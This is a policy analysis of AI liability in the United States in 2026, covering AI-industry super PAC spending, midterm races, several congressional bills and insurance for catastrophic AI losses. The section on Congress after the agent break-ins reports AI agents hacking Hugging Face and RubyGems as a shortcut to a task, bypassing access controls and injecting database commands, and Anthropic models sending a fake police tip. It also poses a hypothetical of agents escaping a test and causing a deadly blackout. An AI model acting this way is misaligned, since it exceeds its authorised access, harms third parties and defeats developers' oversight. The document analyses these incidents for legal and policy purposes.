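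Public First Action works with three super PACs: one supports Democrats, one supports Republicans, and one supports candidates from both parties. By its own count, the group spent more than $63 million on the midterms, which exceeds the confirmed minimum for Leading the Future. Public First supports candidates who want tighter regulation of the AI industry, which would bind its donor, Anthropic, but also Anthropic's competitors.

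Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, outspent these networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that he spent more than $445 million on the election, though it did not connect his spending to AI regulation. It also reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to Republicans. Those sums include donations outside the AI committees.

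### The races

Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from groups supporting him, while the later syndicated report attributed $15 million to Public First alone. Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

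Bores lost after Leading the Future called attention to his record on AI, but the result can't show what voters thought of the RAISE Act. His supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents, and voters had other candidates and issues to consider. The result is even weaker evidence of their views on liability, since the version of the act that Hochul signed did not give victims a right to sue.

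Leading the Future also backed Obernolte in his June primary, seven weeks before he introduced the FRONTIER Act. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* quotes the group's praise for "proven legislative champions". Obernolte had already shown an interest in AI legislation, so the timing does not suggest that the money led him to introduce the bill.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat with Public First's help. In South Carolina, committees on the industry side spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost. Leading the Future also spent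 more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and then supported state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed.

Public First said 10 of its 17 congressional candidates had won. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two others still undecided when the syndicated report appeared. These results are weak evidence of which side voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also concentrated on primaries. In late October, an Intercept analysis relayed by HR NEWS found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

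### The November result

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. These answers combine safety with local disputes over data centers and electricity, and they do not measure voters' views on compensation after a catastrophe.

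Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Those states can change their own tort law unless Congress stops them.

A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed to the 60-vote rule as an obstacle to AI regulation, but it is equally an obstacle to federal immunity. If Congress does nothing, the families in the test case keep their state negligence claim.

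## Congress after the AI agent break-ins, July to December 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the liability debate was mostly about outsiders who might misuse a model. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI had created broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, often by browsing the web or writing and running code. OpenAI traced the break-in mainly to a research model it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The agents hacked the platform as a shortcut to completing a hard task.

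Anthropic soon reported that some of its own models had caused breaches, and Representative Lori Trahan called for congressional hearings, according to CFO Dive. By early October Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

### A harm without an outside attacker

Removing the attacker from the test case shows how this changes the liability question. In this version, the developer gives its own agents a hard problem in an internal test, and they break into a power company's control system and cause a blackout that reaches several hospitals. As before, 200 people die and the damage comes to $3 billion. The developer was careless but not reckless in leaving out a control on the agents' internet access that most competitors used.

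The families' negligence claim is much stronger in the blackout than in the original case. The developer can't argue that a stranger's crime broke the chain of causation or that the stranger would have used a rival's model, and a jury can't assign most of the blame to the stranger. The developer could still blame the power company for weak security. OpenAI's agents sometimes got in with exposed credentials they found, and a power company that left its passwords exposed might have to bear part of the loss.

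Strict liability is also more plausible here under existing law. Ramakrishnan's main doubt was that courts generally refuse to apply it to those who only sell a dangerous thing, but a developer that runs its own agents is engaging in the dangerous activity itself. Strict liability covers only uncommon activities, however, so the developer could still argue that running such agents has become common.

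Products liability would help less, because it applies to commercial sale and distribution, and OpenAI had not sold the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

A break-in that injures nobody can be harder to sue over than the blackout. The victim mostly loses money and working time, and negligence law usually doesn't compensate purely financial loss. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers at least $5,000 in losses sue the hacker, but only if the hacker broke in intentionally. A company that didn't know what its agents were doing can say it didn't intend the break-in. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be criminal for a human without anyone being responsible under current law. The warning may well be right about many of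 the smaller break-ins, but it would be too strong for the blackout, where the families have an ordinary negligence claim.

Developers probably can't escape liability by blaming the software. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement of Agency, another summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024 a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. These rules determine whose act it was, but a plaintiff still has to prove intent or carelessness.

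### Who bore the losses

The incidents first harmed the owners of the affected systems. RubyGems, a software package registry, had to pause new sign-ups in May 2026 after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI says it is investigating. It has also notified dozens of outside organizations about its agents' conduct, which included bypassing access controls and injecting commands into databases. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed by early November had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

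Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI, neither brought by Hugging Face or RubyGems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is fighting the suit, citing the technical report it published, its decision to slow development, and a model it held back for failing its safety standards.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. He wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, and he also objects to its advertising and its service for minors. Such orders would restrain OpenAI without compensating Hugging Face. Companies often settle such losses privately, so the lack of a suit by Hugging Face is not evidence that it went uncompensated.

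The intent requirement is an obstacle for prosecutors too, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal statute that also allows civil suits.

When a customer runs the agent, its contract with the provider may determine who pays. One large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause allocates the loss between the provider and its customer, but it doesn't bind a third party whose system the agent damages.

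### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration responded to calls for new rules by pointing to the courts. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, consider existing liability law a better tool than new rules.

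Bessent's argument counts against immunity, which would remove developers' fear of being sued. His argument is hard to reconcile with the White House's March 2026 framework, which asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's crimes involving their models. The two positions would be consistent if the administration wanted developers to be liable for what their own agents do but not for what outsiders do with their models. The families would then have a claim over the blackout but might have none in the original test case.

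Relying on lawsuits also assumes that victims can win them. A victim whose losses are only financial may have no claim, because hacking law requires intent and negligence law limits recovery for such losses. Declining to write new rules leaves that gap in place.

On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm. It said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The warning may prompt some companies to pay victims, but it doesn't give victims a new right to sue.

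In September, Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as largely voluntary. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a "morally binding" pledge is unenforceable because a company could stop being morally bound. The accord may still matter in a negligence case. If nearly all the leading developers have promised to use outside auditors, a jury could treat that promise as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

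### Hawley's hearing and the AI Agent Accountability Act

Senator Josh Hawley held a subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. Senators questioned AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts, partly about how to hold developers liable (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

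Hawley left it unclear how much fault a victim would have to prove. He argued that AI companies should pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do, and Krishnan described his position as strict developer liability. But he also spoke of products made "in a reckless kind of way", and that week he wrote in the Washington Post that companies should be liable when they design agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The developer in the blackout, which was only careless, would owe full damages under a strict rule but nothing under a recklessness rule.

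The bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced on October 1 is closer to a negligence standard. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer civilly and criminally liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, hacking law would also apply to operators, the people and businesses that run agents, if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss. Software can't be reckless in the way a person can, so a court would probably ask whether the operator was reckless.

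The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would create causes of action against operators and developers. Victims seeking money would presumably sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which already allows private claims.

A company in Hugging Face's position would gain the most, because it would no longer have to prove that the developer meant to break in. After the July disclosures, a developer would also find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know about hacking. The families in the blackout would gain less, because a hacking statute suits claims for computer damage and repair costs better than claims for deaths. They would still depend mainly on state negligence law, and MeriTalk mentions no clause that would displace it.

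In the original test case, the bill would apply to the developer only if the attack was a hack and an agent carried it out. The bill would not cover a biological attack.

Murphy emphasized that heads of AI companies could go to prison. That threat may deter executives whose company could never pay $3 billion in damages, but it doesn't compensate anyone.

### Strict liability in Trahan's CLAIM Act

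On October 7 Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the suits would be for damages. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

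That is strict liability, and it would make a difference when a careful company's agents do harm anyway. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution, a test of new agents still has one chance in a thousand of causing the $3 billion blackout, so the expected damage is $3 million. Under negligence law, courts judge how carefully a company did something and rarely ask whether it was worth doing at all. A developer that has taken those precautions therefore expects to owe nothing, and may run the test even if the results are worth only $1 million to it. Under strict liability, the developer would cancel the test, provided it could pay the $3 billion and so had to consider the full risk.

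The best objection to strict liability for misuse was that it would lead developers to make their models refuse too many useful requests. This objection is weak when a developer's own agents escape from an internal test, because no customer is making requests. In 2023, Arnold asked Congress for strict liability in roughly this situation, when models act on their own.

The objection is stronger when customers run the agents. If a hospital gives an agent far more access than it needs and the agent deletes patient records, the hospital could have prevented the loss more cheaply than the developer. A rule that always made the developer pay would give the hospital less reason to be careful, unless the developer could recover part of the money from the hospital.

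The families' claim in the original test case would depend largely on how the statute defined an agent and what counted as an agent causing harm. If the attacker asked a chatbot for instructions and carried them out himself, the developer could argue that no agent had acted. The families would have a much stronger claim if he ordered an agent to attack a power grid, though the developer would say that the attacker had caused the harm.

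A federal strict liability claim would be more valuable to victims than the negligence claim they have now under state law, and they would benefit most if they could choose between the two. If Congress replaced the state claims with the federal one and narrowed the federal claim during negotiations, victims could end up worse off.

Trahan had also co-written the FRONTIER Act, whose safety rules only officials can enforce. Keeping the CLAIM Act separate lets Congress agree on safety rules without first settling who pays for harm, but it also makes it easy to pass those rules without the damages claim.

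### The Senate talks on a duty of care

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had been negotiating a frontier AI bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The senators had not published the bill's text by September 14.

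A federal duty of care could help the families a great deal if Congress let injured people sue for a breach. The families would then have a federal claim, and the developer could no longer argue that it owed them no duty. If only officials could enforce the duty, it might help the families very little, because they would still depend on their state negligence claim. That claim would survive a clause that overrode only state laws about AI, but it might not survive a broader one.

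Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A duty limited to those risks would cover a biological version of the original test case but not the blackout, even though much of the attention to the issue came after agents broke into other companies' systems.

### Senator Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for frontier AI on the same day as the CLAIM Act draft. Under it, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, auditors would check them before release, and developers would report serious incidents. The summary in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* includes no right to sue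 for damages, though the framework would give people a way to challenge AI-influenced decisions in matters such as employment, health care and credit.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomed the role for the standards institute, whose guidance is usually voluntary, and complained that Cantwell had not addressed the patchwork of state laws. A framework that does not override state laws would not block the families' negligence claim either.

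Even voluntary standards could help that claim. If the institute had recommended the missing control on internet access, the families would no longer need to use competitors' practices to prove that a careful developer would have had it. If the developer had instead followed every standard and the agents had escaped anyway, a jury would be less likely to find it careless.

### Anthropic's draft bill

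Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A spokesperson said the draft represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had been promoting since June. The framework's rules would cover only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

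The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the department could suspend a model based on its own written finding. In June, the government had abruptly forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

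Baker Botts mentions neither a damages claim nor protection from damages in its summary of the draft FRONTIER Act. The draft would preempt some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not negligence law, so the families would probably keep their state claim. They might also have better evidence. If an evaluator had warned the developer before the blackout that its agents could reach the internet, the families could use the warning to prove carelessness, but if the evaluator had found nothing wrong, the developer would show the evaluator's report to the jury.

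The draft differs from Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which let companies choose what went into their safety plans and relied on liability after a catastrophe to make them choose well. In 2026 the company asked for mandatory testing and outside evaluation. As far as the summaries show, it no longer asked Congress to make developers liable for weak plans. Anthropic may think that courts will punish weak plans anyway, but the draft would not strengthen liability as a deterrent, which the company had once described as the better alternative to early enforcement.

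Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Asking Congress to override California's law is consistent with that position only if the federal replacement is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier labs, but he considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

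### Two proposals for a federal floor

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had used the same short name for a separate proposal in July.

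Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations, but those penalties would not compensate the families. She also described the bill as a floor that would let states adopt stronger protections, and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A state could presumably still make developers strictly liable for their agents.

Trahan was by then rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only state AI laws that were less strict than the federal law. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and would face disclosure and audit rules when they used AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The changes that Lau and colleagues relay from Politico do not include a right to sue for damages. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

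A federal floor protects victims well from limits Congress might place on their claims, but less well from limits set by their own state. If a state enacted a liability shield like the one in SB 3444, its supporters would argue that the shield does not fall below the federal floor because the federal rules cover disclosure and audits, not damages. A clause preserving tort claims would only prevent the federal act itself from blocking the families' claims. To stop a state from granting immunity, Congress would have to forbid it expressly or create a federal claim.

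### Support for testing is not support for paying

In his September 12 essay, Amodei urged the industry to develop AI capabilities more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

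Slowing development, testing models and letting the government block them are all ways to prevent a catastrophe. A company can sincerely support all of them and still oppose having to pay for the damage if one happens. Hawley complained about this at his hearing, criticizing "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He also accused executives of wanting an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

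His charge is partly fair. Anthropic's draft and the White House accord would both subject developers to outside checks, and neither is known to increase what developers would owe, though neither is known to reduce it. Altman's agreement with Amodei is poor evidence that OpenAI had stopped supporting the liability protection it sought from the White House in 2025 and backed in Illinois, because Amodei's essay was about the pace of development. OpenAI's defense against the California suit is also weak evidence of its general position, since almost any defendant would contest such a claim.

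Amodei compares AI with aircraft, and a developer that wanted to copy aviation would accept both certification and liability. Certification prevents some accidents, but people can still sue the manufacturer when a certified plane crashes. Those lawsuits compensate victims of many crashes and give the manufacturer a reason to do more than the regulator requires.

The administration's position is almost the opposite of the companies' public one. Bessent wants developers to be liable but opposes new safety rules. Anthropic supports new safety rules and has not asked for more liability. Both might accept leaving the families with the negligence claim they already have under current law.

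### Where the bills stood in early December

None of the proposals had become law.

| Proposal | New damages claim for victims | State law | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune talks | Undecided in public | Would override state AI laws | No text by mid-September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably, for hacking | No displacement reported | Announced October 1 |
| CLAIM Act | Yes, even if the developer took reasonable care | Unclear | Discussion draft, October 7 |
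| Cantwell framework | None reported | Not addressed | Outline, October 7 |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Overrides some AI safety laws; negligence probably survives | Private draft, confirmed October 16 |
| SAFE AI Act | Unclear; civil penalties promised | Federal floor | Outline, November 19; text still to come |
| FRONTIER Act rewrite | None reported | Federal floor | In preparation; the July bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November |

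On December 4, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should preempt state ones. The leading proposals it listed were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports, transparency rules and a way to shut systems down; liability was not among them. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, had asked in November for AI liability rules and for government power to halt dangerous models.

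Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities will probably be more willing to regulate developers, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, which gives Democrats a reason to seek terms he might accept. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. If they did, they would have to decide how to handle its recommendation on developers' liability for other people's crimes. That decision would determine whether the families in the original test case could still sue the developer.

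## Insurance and what the companies could pay

The families would receive the full $3 billion verdict only if the developer could pay it. The richest developers now have enough money to do so. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. A $3 billion verdict might bankrupt a smaller frontier developer, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt even the richest.

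### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any year, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected annual loss (the cost multiplied by the chance) is $1 billion for society but only $100 million for the developer. A precaution that cost $300 million a year and halved the chance would save society an average of $500 million a year but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that considered only the damages it would have to pay would skip it.

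Strict liability doesn't change this result, because the developer would owe the full trillion dollars but could still pay only a tenth of it. Under negligence, the incentive is twice as strong, because a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing if the catastrophe happened anyway. That would save it $100 million a year, which is still too little to justify the precaution. Punitive damages add no incentive when the developer already can't pay the compensation it owes.

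Anthropic couldn't pay a trillion-dollar claim out of its market value. When the company went public in November, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar securities, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But that value belongs to the shareholders, who normally don't have to pay a company's debts. Anthropic could raise money by selling new shares, but it would have to sell them after the disaster, to investors who knew about the claim.

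After a catastrophe, Anthropic's shares might be worth very little. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a month later, although no catastrophe had occurred in between. Anthropic warns investors that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Even a rival's disaster could therefore destroy much of Anthropic's value.

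A high share price can still make a company careful. If the catastrophe would wipe out $1 trillion of shareholders' wealth, the precaution saves them an average of $500 million a year, whatever a court later decides. This is a serious reply to the claim that rich developers have too little to lose. But the incentive depends on managers estimating the risk correctly and fearing a disaster more than falling behind competitors, and it does not compensate victims.

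Victims would have to share a company's cash with its other creditors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. thezvi estimates Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

### What insurers cover now

Most businesses carry a commercial general liability policy, which covers injuries and property damage they cause. Many of these policies don't mention AI and may cover harm from it by default. But by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't necessarily put a filed exclusion in every policy, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited.

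Small differences in an exclusion's wording could decide who pays. Some exclusions apply only to claims "for" a particular kind of loss, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output. In the blackout case, where the developer's own agents escape from a test, the families might also sue the power company for leaving its passwords exposed. Under the broader wording, the power company's insurer could refuse to pay because an AI agent's output had caused the blackout. Bloomberg Law argues that policyholders should for now worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents and professional services, which insurers can also apply to AI.

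Insurers also sell policies specifically for AI. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this market to cyber insurance, where insurers first covered hacking by default, then excluded it, and eventually sold separate policies. Armilla, a specialist firm, began offering cover for chatbot errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is another specialist.

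Some of the new policies are poorly suited to a catastrophe. They may cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, which would exclude the attacker's use in the test case. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, and an insurer could argue that every frontier model is one.

Little is publicly known about frontier developers' insurance. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is a tenth of the damage in the test case, though OpenAI may have bought more since. Insurers had refused to provide comprehensive cover, and OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay claims. OpenAI had raised roughly $60 billion. Anthropic was already using its own money toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

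Reserving investors' money for claims doesn't increase what a company can pay, since victims who win in court can already pursue its assets. Keeping the money in a separate fund would help victims if other creditors couldn't reach it and managers couldn't spend it on chips. An outside insurer adds its own money and has a reason to check how the company behaves.

### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

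Anthropic's prospectus, made public in late October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The risk section of SpaceX's filing took up 38 of more than 250 pages, Boston 25 News reports.

Anthropic tells investors that its insurance may not be enough to cover claims over misuse by outsiders, its models' own behavior, or their use in high-risk settings. National Law Review quotes the company as saying it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic doubts any single insurer has the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophe, and says the whole insurance industry may not either.

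Anthropic is also unsure how courts will treat its agents, which can work inside a customer's systems for days with little supervision and might delete data or move money. It lists as open questions whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they legally bind whoever deployed it. Anthropic's contracts limit what customers can claim, but it warns that these limits may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Even if courts enforced the limits, they would not bind the families in the test case.

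Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, so lawyers have reason to list every risk they can. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. The length of Anthropic's list is poor evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. Its statement about insurance is better evidence, because the company knows what insurers have offered it.

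OpenAI, which may go public as early as 2027, has not published a comparable document. The lawsuits against it are a better guide to its current exposure.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By early September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Thirty of them were new and concerned a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. They brought the total over that attack to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

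These claims resemble the test case more closely than the suits over suicides do, because a user attacked other people. The same is true of a suit by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT either failed to recognize the threat in the accused gunman's conversations or was never properly designed to, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The developer in the test case would make similar arguments about duty and foreseeability, so the 200 families could judge their prospects better from a ruling on them than from any decision so far.

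A state court in San Francisco is handling 12 other cases together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of them. Five concern deaths, and in four the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California criminal law against deliberately encouraging suicide.

OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these proceedings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the plaintiffs will probably lose their products liability claims. In the case over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI also blames the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT.

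A recent case against social media companies may help the plaintiffs. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict because there was evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm regardless of what users posted. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) cautions that courts may treat language models differently and that Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction between design and content is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the content.

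On October 14 eight states also sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and asking for civil penalties and court orders (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so they are closer to one case than to eight. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Over a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios.

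The number of suits is a poor guide to how many OpenAI will lose. In one of them, a man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped their case against her for lack of evidence. If 50 suits cost OpenAI an average of $20 million each, it would owe $1 billion, more than three times the insurance it reportedly held in 2025. But its annualized revenue was $50 billion, according to an October Reuters report cited by The Paypers. With that much revenue, the pending suits over injuries and deaths could exhaust OpenAI's insurance without threatening its survival.

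### How the nuclear industry shares the cost

In the 1950s American insurers would not cover the worst accident that a nuclear power plant might cause, and companies would not build plants without protection. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers:

| Part of the damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | The private insurance that the operator of a large reactor must carry for each site |
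| From there to a little over $16 billion | All operators of large reactors together, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 percent surcharge |
| Anything more | Nobody is obliged to, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation |

The $500 million figure dates from January 2024 and the $158 million figure from an inflation adjustment in late 2023. The operators of all the large reactors in the United States, about 95 in total, would contribute no matter whose plant had the accident. They would pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so victims of a major accident might wait several years for the full amount.

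The operators don't set this shared money aside in advance. The arrangement has existed for a long time, but no American accident has been costly enough to require them to pay it.

### Trout's version for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon, or whether they affected critical infrastructure.

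The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, so victims could not sue the cloud company that hosted the model or the business that built a product on it. There would be fewer lawsuits, and insurers would not have to pay for the same disaster under several companies' policies. Trout also argues that developers can usually prevent such harm at the lowest cost, especially as models become more autonomous.

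In the test case, the developer's insurer would pay the $3 billion if the cap were high enough. Trout doesn't say whether the developer could still argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. He suggests biological and similar weapons as a criterion, which implies he wants to cover at least some misuse.

Trout wants insurance to be compulsory mainly because developers can't pay for the worst catastrophes. He also worries that the companies most willing to take risks will win the market because they underestimate the danger. A premium makes developers pay every year for a remote risk that an optimistic founder could otherwise ignore. Requiring every developer to buy cover also prevents insurers from ending up with only the riskiest developers as customers.

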